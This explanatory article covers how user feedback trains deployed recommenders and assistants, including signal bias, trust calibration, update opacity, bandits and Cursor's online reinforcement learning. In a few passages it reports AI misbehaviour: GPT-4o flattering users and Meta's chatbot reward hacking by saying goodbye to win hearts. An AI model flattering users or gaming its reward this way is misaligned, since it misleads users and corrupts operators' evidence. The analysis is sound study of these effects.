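# How user feedback adjusts deployed AI recommendations, and what it does to transparency and trust

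## What a feedback loop is, and what calibrated trust means

Many AI systems make recommendations. A video app picks the next clip, a code editor proposes the next line, and a chatbot advises on a contract. Most of these systems keep changing after release, because the companies that run them record how people respond and use the records to adjust later recommendations. This creates a feedback loop, which *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines for recommender systems as a process in which people's choices supply the training data and the system's outputs then influence their later choices. The loop determines what people see and supplies much of the evidence they use to judge the system, so it affects whether they follow its advice when they should.

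### One turn of a loop

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off their phones at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small constant to the ranking score of these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one of the about 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

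Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with a control group of 100,000 other users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, the boosted group still spent 3.6% more time on the app at night. Over those eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of its recommendations than of the control group's, and books a 2.4% smaller share.

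Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranking model had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity material and so seldom showed it to them. On this account, the campaign showed them the material, they watched it, and later updates to the model used their viewing data. The platform also trains partly on pooled reactions, so a video that the boosted group enjoyed could rank higher for users who never received the boost. The researchers could not inspect the model, and they consider the alternative that the clips simply advertised celebrity content. Against this, they point out that recommendations shifted most towards categories that celebrity fans already received, whereas users' willingness to watch what the feed offered rose generally, without that pattern. However, celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games, which does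 not fit their explanation well. Random assignment makes the lasting rise in use hard to dispute, but the mechanism behind it is a reasonable inference.

This loop has four stages. The first is exposure, when the system shows a person an item. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) note in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that only recommended items receive feedback, so if the system wrongly predicts that someone would dislike an item, the mistake can go uncorrected for as long as the system doesn't recommend that item.

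The person then reacts by watching, swiping on, accepting, complaining or giving up. The people whom a system serves worst may leave, and the system then stops receiving their reactions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of non-native speakers, who may stop using voice assistants that misunderstand them.

Interpretation turns the reaction into data a model can train on. *RECAP* (2026), a design for short-video recommendation, adopts a production rule that counts a view as positive if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video, and negative otherwise. If someone stops watching at the sixth second because their bus has arrived, the model is trained as if they had rejected the video.

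The last stage is the update, in which the operator changes the system to fit the signals. An update can fit the signals well and still defeat a purpose that nobody recorded. This is roughly what happened to the sleep campaign, where more watching counted as a better match.

Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a system's biases, depending on which part of the system they act on, so a loop is not in itself a defect. They also distinguish between recommendations that change the data the model trains on and recommendations that change the person, for instance when a run of news articles shifts a reader's political opinion. These effects are easy to confuse in practice, because an operator who sees a user clicking on more of something cannot tell from the clicks alone whether the system has found an existing taste or helped to create one.

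### Rankers and assistants, personal and global changes

The video platform runs a ranker, a system that chooses among items that already exist. It narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates, scores each for the particular user and moment, and sends the 10 to 20 highest to the phone. A generative assistant composes its recommendation instead. A recommender called "generative" can still be a ranker for the purposes of feedback. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for live-stream shopping at the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its model generates a short code that points to an existing advertisement.

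Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a feedback loop on an AI assistant. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key or reject by typing on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model receives more than 400 million requests a day. The company gives acceptances a positive value and rejections a negative one, adjusts the model, and releases the new version to users, whose reactions are used for the next adjustment. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes an hour and a half to two hours.

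Recommenders and assistants share the same four stages, but mistakes spread differently in each. A video remains the same item after people react to it, so an operator can count how often the ranker has shown it and can take it down. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so there is no lasting item for a reaction to attach to. The reaction instead adjusts the model's general tendencies, which also affect its answers to quite different questions. This is how a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025, as OpenAI's early assessment suggested.

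Changes also differ in whom they affect. Personalisation changes what one user gets. On the video platform it works largely through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a user's tastes and depends mainly on that user's own viewing. A global update changes components that all users share, such as the numbers that describe each video or the weights in the scoring formula. The division is easier to see with chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can remember preferences and details from a person's past chats, files and connected apps to tailor its responses to that person. Training has a separate switch, which is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. But the company may also use memories to improve its models for everyone, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

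Users may be able to find and undo the cause when recommendations go wrong because of something in their own history. But if the problem follows a global update, the cause may have nothing to do with their behaviour, and clearing their viewing history may not help.

### Three meanings of transparency

People who ask for a transparent recommender may want any of three things, and a system can provide one without the others.

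Users may want to know which of their actions, or which features of the case, led the system to make a particular recommendation. They may also want to know what the system has learned about them. A list of saved memories shows this fairly directly, but an embedding has to be translated before the person it describes can understand it. Finally, users may want to know whether the system has changed. Someone could read a sound explanation of today's recommendation, and every memory the system holds, without discovering that last week's model would have advised the opposite.

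Hatherley calls this last kind of ignorance "update opacity", meaning that even an expert user cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) places the problem mainly among users who already know a system and have confidence in it. They have spent months learning when it is right, and after an update some of that learning is out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) add in *Update Opacity* that nobody may have recorded the change, or the record may be in technical documentation that a doctor has no time to open during acute care. Even a doctor who opens it may find nothing there that helps with the patient.

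Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about a change: operators should do so when it is large enough to affect how much users ought to rely on the system. They think announcing every change would bury the ones that matter. *TWIN* (2023) describes a Kuaishou system that sent fresh model parameters to its live service every five minutes, which would mean 288 announcements a day. But if operators announce nothing, users can miss major changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch, and a user who knew only the name had little reason to think that anything had changed.

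### Trust, reliance and calibration

The question of how far people should rely on machines is older than recommender systems. The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which draws on research into autopilots, plant controllers and similar equipment. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the autopilot fly or accepting a suggestion.

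Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because they trust their own skill even less. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. The trust they reported correlated only weakly with how they acted on the advice, so a satisfaction survey is poor evidence about reliance.

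Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. People who trust a system more than its capability warrants (overtrust) tend to rely on it where they should not, and people who trust it too little (distrust) tend to reject help that would have served them. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if a system that is right 60% of the time earns nearly the same trust as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity can be functional, meaning that a person trusts some parts of a system more than others, or temporal, meaning that their trust changes as the system's capability changes.

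These distinctions matter because calibrated trust has to hold case by case as well as overall. A programmer may know how often an assistant is right on average and still accept all of its database code, where it is weak, and rewrite all of its tests, where it is strong. Temporal specificity is particularly hard to achieve in a system that its operator updates every few hours, since the user has to track a capability that changes without notice.

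Lee and See therefore advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them. Raising trust would have helped at the mills but done harm on the ship. Another reason not to aim for greater trust is that it is easy to raise by means unrelated to a system's capability. In studies they review, cool colours and a balanced layout made websites seem more trustworthy, as did a formal photograph of the author beside a research article. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can understand it well enough to use it properly.

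Lee and See argue that trust in a system should rest on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Purpose deserves more attention in recommenders than it usually gets. Ye and colleagues weight each training example by how far the shopper went, from entering a live sale to placing an order, and also by the shopper's long-term value to advertisers and the revenue the advertisement brings. A shopper could get an accurate account of which clicks led to a recommendation without learning that the system weights some people's clicks differently for commercial reasons.

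### The central difficulty

Trust has its own feedback loop. Lee and See observe that people mostly learn what automation can do by using it. Someone who distrusts a system uses it little, so they see little that could change their mind. Someone who trusts it highly checks it less often, and their trust may keep growing through occasional faults. The autopilots and plant controllers in the automation literature did not change because an operator trusted them, but a recommender that trains on feedback learns from users' judgements of what it shows them.

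Suppose a programmer trusts an assistant too much and accepts a faulty function. The log records an acceptance, and training on it makes the model more likely to produce similar functions. If a programmer trusts the assistant too little and rejects a correct function, training makes similar functions less likely. In both cases, training treats the user's miscalibrated trust as information about the quality of the code.

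Cursor's own results show how the system can in turn change the evidence users rely on to judge it. After training on acceptances and rejections, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. This was the aim, and it spares programmers much distraction, but it also removes many of the failures from the record they see. Programmers who judge the assistant by that record will rate it more highly, even if it has become no better at the problems for which it no longer makes suggestions.

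One response is to wait for later evidence. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a later Cursor assistant that carries out whole coding tasks. They measure, among other things, whether its edits persist in the user's code. This is better evidence than a keypress because faults have had time to appear. But an edit can also persist because the programmer trusted the assistant and never checked its work.

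## Collecting feedback: which signals to use and what each one measures

Code that survives because nobody checked it is one example of a general problem. Operators can seldom observe directly whether a recommendation served the user, so they record a related signal, such as a click or a rating, and train on that. The most plentiful signals are by-products of using the system. To learn what people think on reflection, an operator usually has to interrupt them and ask, and many will not answer.

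| Signal | What it measures | How plentiful | How soon it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, thumbs, emoji reactions | A deliberate opinion of one item or answer | Rare | Seconds to minutes | Some people are much more likely to rate than others |
| "Interested" and "not interested" buttons | A wish for more or less of something | Very rare | Seconds | The click does not identify the "something" |
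| Clicks and watch time | Attention | Almost every item shown | Seconds to minutes | Prominent positions attract clicks, and attention is not satisfaction |
| Acceptance of a suggestion | A first judgement that it looks useful | Almost every suggestion | Seconds | Short, easy suggestions do best |
| Later deletion or retention | Whether the suggestion survived use | Most accepted suggestions | Minutes to days | Unchecked errors and temporary fixes survive too |
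| Follow-up messages | What the user found wrong or missing | Common in long conversations | The next turn | Corrections come mixed with personal preferences and new requests |
| Surveys | An answer to the operator's own question | Rare, but the operator chooses whom to ask | Seconds to weeks | Many people ignore them, and the wording matters |

### Ratings and the people who give them

In 2006, listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, could rate songs from one to five. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random, then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given during normal use. The 5,400 listeners gave far fewer fours and fives to the random songs. Those who rated the same song on both occasions gave it similar ratings, so the listeners had not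 become stricter for the study.

Two distortions contribute to the gap. First, listeners could rate only what the service played, and they could steer it towards music they already liked. Second, they chose which of those songs to rate. In the survey, 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", against 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Data collected this way therefore largely leaves out mild opinions.

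Ratings can understate satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 responses and 80% of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, the log will hold 80 positive ratings (1% of 8,000) and 60 negative ones (3% of 2,000). Satisfaction would then appear to be 57% (80 of 140).

The odds of a positive rating in the log equal the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' rating rates. Here, that is 4 × 1/3, or 80 to 60. An operator who knew the ratio could divide it out and recover the true 80%, but the log does not contain it. The same 140 ratings would appear if 57% of responses satisfied users and everyone rated equally often, or if only 31% of responses satisfied users and satisfied users were three times as likely to rate. Collecting ten times as many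 ratings would only narrow the margin of error around the same 57%.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated biased chatbot ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic cut the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough estimates of how often people send a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Without those estimates, comparable models were wrong by 22 to 33 points. They suggest that operators can get the estimates from the feedback channel itself. That seems optimistic, since the number of thumbs depends on both people's willingness to rate and the quality of what they are rating. Asking a random sample of users would be safer.

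People who give feedback may be more or less satisfied than users as a whole. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support sessions at a consumer-goods firm, of which only 537, about 6%, ended with a rating. They used GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction from every transcript. Sessions with a rating averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the estimated average for all sessions was 2.91, so the customers who left ratings were happier than customers overall. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model's estimates correlated with customers' own ratings at about 0.65. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found the opposite pattern for written comments. In two product surveys, people who added one were somewhat less satisfied than respondents as a whole.

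Thumbs ratings can still be useful for comparing two versions of a system that run at the same time. If the ratio between the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users is the same for both versions, the better version will have the higher share of positive ratings, even though neither share accurately measures satisfaction. The comparison fails when the change affects who rates. For example, a chattier assistant might prompt more of its satisfied users to leave a rating.

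### Buttons for more and less

Meta (2022) describes buttons on Facebook that let people ask to see more or less content like a given post. Someone might press these buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day, so the company has a few orders of magnitude less data from the buttons than from ordinary interactions.

The clicks are also hard to interpret. A person who presses "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new car may want fewer posts by the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Some people like a post and then ask for less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough of it. If the system removes posts about cars when the user wanted fewer posts by the cousin, the user may reasonably conclude that the button does nothing.

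Because button data was scarce, Meta first trained a model on likes and similar behaviour, then adjusted it with the button data. Most people never press either button, so Meta did not count a missing response as a "no". A model trained to treat all these people as uninterested would have given very low predictions for many users. Meta has kept adding such buttons. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports a "Not Interested" button for short videos.

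### Clicks, watch time and position

Clicks and watch time come from nearly everyone, including people who would never rate anything. But a click depends on whether the person saw the item as well as whether they wanted it. People usually start at the top of a list, and many never reach the bottom.

In a simple model, the click rate is the chance that a user looks at a position multiplied by the chance that a user who looks wants the item there. Suppose 90% of users look at the first position and 30% at the fifth. An item that 10% of people want will get a click rate of 9% in first place, and an item that 20% want will get 6% in fifth. A ranker that trains on raw clicks will keep the less wanted item on top, where it will continue to get more clicks. To separate the two effects, an operator can swap items' positions at random for a small share of traffic and measure how the click rate changes.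 The operator can then give more weight to clicks on items that users were unlikely to see.

Even a click on an item that everyone saw may be weak evidence of interest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3% and a recall of 45.4%, which means that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified, and the rules missed more than half of the true matches. According to Meta, models trained only on engagement tend to favour videos with high short-term value over those that match lasting interests.

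Some users also click or skip on purpose to shape what they will see next, as people described in interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025). The log does not distinguish these actions from spontaneous ones. For example, someone may skip a video they enjoy because they think watching it would bring twenty more like it, and the system records the skip as a dislike.

### Accepted and kept suggestions

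Programmers accept or reject almost every suggestion from code assistants such as Cursor's. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. But rewarding length has risks too. An early version of the retrained model padded its completions with unnecessary comments.

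*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent records the code a programmer ends up with. The system uses the text just before and just after the cursor as two markers, and counts the task as unfinished while both remain and the programmer is working between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the markers, the system takes the code between them as the final version. A second language model then trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion.

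This signal is more informative than a verdict because it includes the code the assistant should have proposed, even where the programmer rejected its attempt. It is also plentiful because more than 10,000 daily users each generate about 273 requests a day. Over five months of work on this method, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The assistant's share of all code written rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%, which is a reason not to judge the gain by acceptance alone. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround, which the model would learn as the right answer.

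### Follow-up messages in conversation

A chat user who asks for a y-axis label after receiving a chart gives feedback without pressing a button, and the message contains the correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied whether models can learn from such messages. They used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

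Users rarely gave praise. In the LMSYS data, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with users encouraging the model to go along. A system trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn from these exchanges too.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, use users' complaints to rewrite the answers they had complained about. They trained two smaller models on rewrites from 20,000 conversations and, for comparison, trained the same models on new answers to randomly chosen requests. The complaint-based training did better in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, it did worse in all four. One model scored 23.4 on WildBench after training on rewrites based on WildChat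 complaints, compared with 28.7 after training on the random requests and 26.0 before either.

Some of the noise probably came from the method of finding complaints, which also used GPT-4o-mini. In a check against the hand-labelled conversations, the model caught only 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback is good but the usual way of measuring its benefit is faulty. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for instance by replacing the name of one software library with another, and asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 80.8% and 49.2%. In a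 test using 1,000 complaints from real conversations, including the complaint raised Gemini's rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

They then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick the better answer. In the real conversations, it picked the answer that fixed the problem 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for the smaller model's. It tended to favor changes in style over changes in substance. In another test, a model judged less accurately on problems it couldn't fix without help. Automatic judges could therefore undervalue feedback where a model needs it most.

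The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that automatic judges often prefer answers written without the feedback, but they disagree about why. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' evidence is strong for planted errors, where they knew the right answer and their automatic check agreed closely with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real conversations, agreement was poor, at 0.24, and the check also tested whether an answer had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it. They revised answers but did no training, so they have not overturned the WildBench result. GPT-4 scored that result, though, so a biased judge may explain part of it. A complaint seems to carry information about the answer it follows, but whether training on thousands of complaints makes a model better in general is still unsettled.

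The usefulness of complaints may depend on sorting them first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. A user who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not correcting a mistake. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to the parts of a single message. One of its examples combines a factual correction, a request for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem. The correction belongs in the model's default behaviour, the analogy suits only some situations, and the poem has no bearing on the original answer. If training doesn't separate these parts, other users may start getting kitchen analogies they didn't request.

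### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection and live use of one rare signal, the heart that users can add to a response from Meta's chatbot by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers chose hearts because Meta's traffic yields enough of them, their meaning seems clear, and they correlate with continued use. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who like the chatbot from the start may be more likely both to give positive feedback and to keep using it.

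Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the helpfulness and safety scores in the chatbot's reward signal. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, which gave hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. Because only 0.1% of responses received a heart to begin with, a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses.

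The side effects affected far more conversations than that. Helpfulness scores in offline tests fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one, and safety scores also dropped. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model had therefore learned to say goodbye, in one example to a user who had just said hello. This is reward hacking, which means increasing the reward signal in a way that doesn't serve its purpose.

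The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which suggests that hearts largely measured how an answer felt. If the warmer tone leads people to rely on the chatbot more, they will do so without evidence that it has become more accurate.

### Surveys and the question they ask

With a survey, the operator decides whom to ask and about what. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. They placed questions at random points in the video feed and included videos that people had skipped, which avoids some of the bias in clicks. They also weighted the answers to correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents.

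One study tested whether three survey questions helped predict who would return the next day: whether the video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. Each question was tested on a separate set of roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses. A model using behaviour and demographics was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about coming back raised this to 83%, while the other two made no significant difference.

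The choice is easy for a company that wants people to return. But the result also means that "worth your time" differs from "will come back", so an operator that treats return visits as proof of satisfaction may be serving its own interest more than the user's. All three questions appeared immediately after the video, too early to detect regret that sets in the next morning. Later surveys can detect it, but people forget individual items, so their answers are harder to connect to a particular recommendation.

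Smaller operators have trouble getting users to answer questions at all. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform for news recommendation that uses surveys to learn about "passive" readers, whose behaviour reveals little. The platform keeps its surveys short by asking one question per topic, and its researchers are considering whether they need to offer incentives.

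### A procedure for choosing signals

The most workable arrangement pairs a plentiful signal with a slower but more accurate one. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) frames the problem this way, with dense behavioural data for learning and sparse questionnaires to guide that learning. Facebook does much the same, using a small model trained to predict survey answers from the main system's existing predictions. Meta can then use a few thousand answers a day to estimate responses for every video. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and in a test with more than 10 million users low survey ratings fell by 6.84%.

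1. Decide what the system is for, in words its users would accept, and find the slow signal closest to that. For a coding assistant it might be code that still passes its tests a month later.
2. Choose a plentiful signal with a clear meaning, and check on a random sample of users how well it predicts the slow one. Repeat the check after each major update, because training on a signal can change what it measures.
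3. Log everything the system showed as well as what people clicked, with the position, the time and the model version. Where the system picks items at random, record the probability too. Without this, nobody can later tell an item that users rejected from one they never saw.
4. Record when a rating button or survey appeared and who ignored it, so that it is possible to compare the people who answered with those who did not.
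5. Keep some of the slow signal out of training and use it only for checking. Read samples of the output as well, since neither signal may cover the thing that goes wrong. Han and colleagues confirmed the change in tone partly by reading responses.

Such logs are sensitive, and a single tap can collect a lot of data. Each training example for Meta's heart predictor included up to ten turns of the conversation, and hearts were most common in areas such as companionship and personal writing. Users may not expect a heart to share that much, so an operator should say next to the button what it will collect, ask separately for permission to train on it, and remove identifying details before anyone uses it. Dong and colleagues filter out passwords and personal information for this reason. If people with the most private questions are the most likely to refuse permission, the operator will learn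 least about how well the system serves them, and should not assume that the remaining users represent them.

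## Turning feedback into changed behaviour

After choosing its signals, an operator has to decide what they should change. When someone skips a cookery video, the system could show less cookery for the rest of the session, store a lasting note about the person, lower the video's score for everyone, or retrain the model that ranks every video. These options differ in how quickly they take effect, how many people a single reaction affects, and how easily the operator can undo the change.

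| Method | Typical delay | Whom one person's feedback affects | How to undo it | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking within a session | Seconds | That person, for that session | Start a new session | It follows passing moods and needs no training |
| Stored memory | The next message or chat | That person, until someone deletes the note | Delete the note | The user can read it |
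| Bandit algorithm | Minutes to a day | Everyone who might see the item | Correct the item's counts | It learns quickly about new items |
| Online reinforcement learning | Hours | Every user of the model | Restore an earlier version, losing later improvements too | The model learns from reactions to its current behaviour |
| Periodic retraining | Weeks or months | Every user of the model | Restore an earlier version | There is time to test each version |

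Feedback can also affect recommendations indirectly. A skip that changes one session usually also stays in the log, and the operator may train the model on it weeks later.

### Changes for one user

Re-ranking within a session changes the model's input without changing the model. The app sends the user's last few actions with each request, so three skipped cookery clips can lower the scores of similar clips within seconds. If the skips didn't reflect the user's interests, that user gets a few minutes of odd recommendations and nobody else is affected.

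Stored memory works over a longer period. If a chatbot has stored a note that a user is vegan, it can add the note to its input whenever that user asks for a recipe. The user can find and delete the note, but nobody can pick out one person's contribution to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Memory runs out of room, however. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small language models play two text games without telling them the rules. The models wrote down lessons from earlier games, and the researchers added these notes to the input for later ones. Success rates rose and then levelled off, which the researchers attributed to the notes filling up the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. They then trained the models to play without the notes as they had played with them, and success rates rose past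 the earlier plateau. Training makes room for more lessons, but nobody can then remove a lesson by deleting a line from the notes. This trade-off probably also applies to learning personal preferences, although that is very different from learning a game.

### Bandits: deciding which item to try next

A bandit algorithm keeps a running estimate of how well each item does and uses these estimates to choose what to show. The name comes from a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, who can learn which one pays best only by pulling them. A recommender has the same problem with new items, because the operator can learn whether an item is good only by showing it and risking a poor recommendation.

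Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for dividing patients between treatments in clinical trials, is a common solution. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the version for outcomes such as clicks. The system models an item's click rate with a beta distribution, a curve over rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Both parameters start at 1, which treats every click rate as equally likely (a uniform prior). Each click adds one to the first parameter, and each showing without a click adds one to the second. The curve's mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, and the curve narrows as the counts grow.

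Suppose item A has had 8 clicks in 100 showings and item B has had 1 in 5. A's curve is Beta(9, 93), with a mean of 8.8%, and B's is Beta(2, 5), with a mean of 29%. The system draws one random click rate from each curve and shows the item with the higher draw. B's draw is higher about 90% of the time, so the system usually shows B next.

A greedy system, which always shows the item with the highest mean, would also choose B at this point. But if B then gets no clicks in 20 more showings, its curve becomes Beta(2, 25), with a mean of 7.4%. The greedy system returns to A and may never try B again, while Thompson sampling still picks B about 35% of the time. Continuing to try B is sensible because an item that 10% of viewers would click has a 12% chance of getting no clicks in 20 showings.

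Thompson sampling also avoids wasting recommendations on items already tested enough to show that they do worse. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded 60% of the time over many tries, another has succeeded 40% of the time over many tries, and a new option has an estimated success rate of 40% from very few tries. Thompson sampling picks the new option 18% of the time and the well-tested 40% option almost never. A system that explored by choosing at random would try both equally often.

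*Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) points out that textbook bandits update after every observation, but online services update in batches on their own schedule. With hourly batches, B would get about 90% of the showings for a whole hour, however badly it did. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists the drawbacks, including that users see weak items for the full cycle and strong new items take longer to be discovered. Part of the problem is the uniform prior, which gives an unseen item an expected click rate of 50%. The paper proposes tying the prior to how items currently perform. If both curves in the example had started from Beta(1, 11), which has a mean of about 8%, B would get 63% of the next showings.

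Conditions can also change between batches. If people click more at weekends, an item that was shown mostly on a Saturday will look better than it is. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* therefore bases its estimates on comparisons between items, which should be more reliable than absolute click rates when everybody's behaviour shifts together.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to choose a reward. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes push notifications at a large online marketplace, where a bandit chose among five messages and sent a random one 10% of the time. The random messages gave the researchers unbiased data for comparing possible rewards. In an earlier test, a reward that arrived more often seemed to speed up learning, but none of the candidates reliably beat the policy already in use.

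One person's feedback can have a large effect in a bandit. If the only viewer who clicked on B had scrolled past it, B would have got 58% of the next showings, not 90%. Turning one of A's misses into a click would change the split by less than two percentage points. How often a new item is shown therefore depends heavily on how its first viewers respond. The operator can correct a fraudulent click by changing a count, provided the log records where the click came from.

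### Online reinforcement learning: Cursor Tab

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. Cursor applies it online, to a model that people are already using.

Cursor's Tab model had to learn when to make no suggestion, because wrong ones distract programmers. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot used a separate small model in 2022 to score each situation on 11 features, and the editor hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead chose to train Tab itself to hold back weak suggestions.

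The rewards in the company's explanation are 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25 and is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises reward will therefore show the first and withhold the second, even though nobody has written a 25% rule into the software. Rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection would set the threshold at any chosen t in the same way.

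These numbers reflect a judgement that, for programmers, one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones. Some programmers would surely set a different rate, but a shared model applies the same one to all of them. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

Jackson and colleagues also explain why Cursor has to release new versions so often. The training method, called policy gradient, adjusts the model's weights to make suggestions that were well rewarded more likely. The calculation is only valid for suggestions from the current model. After an update, the old log contains many reactions to suggestions the new model would rarely make, and few to the ones it now prefers. To get fresh ("on-policy") data, Cursor has to release every intermediate version to users.

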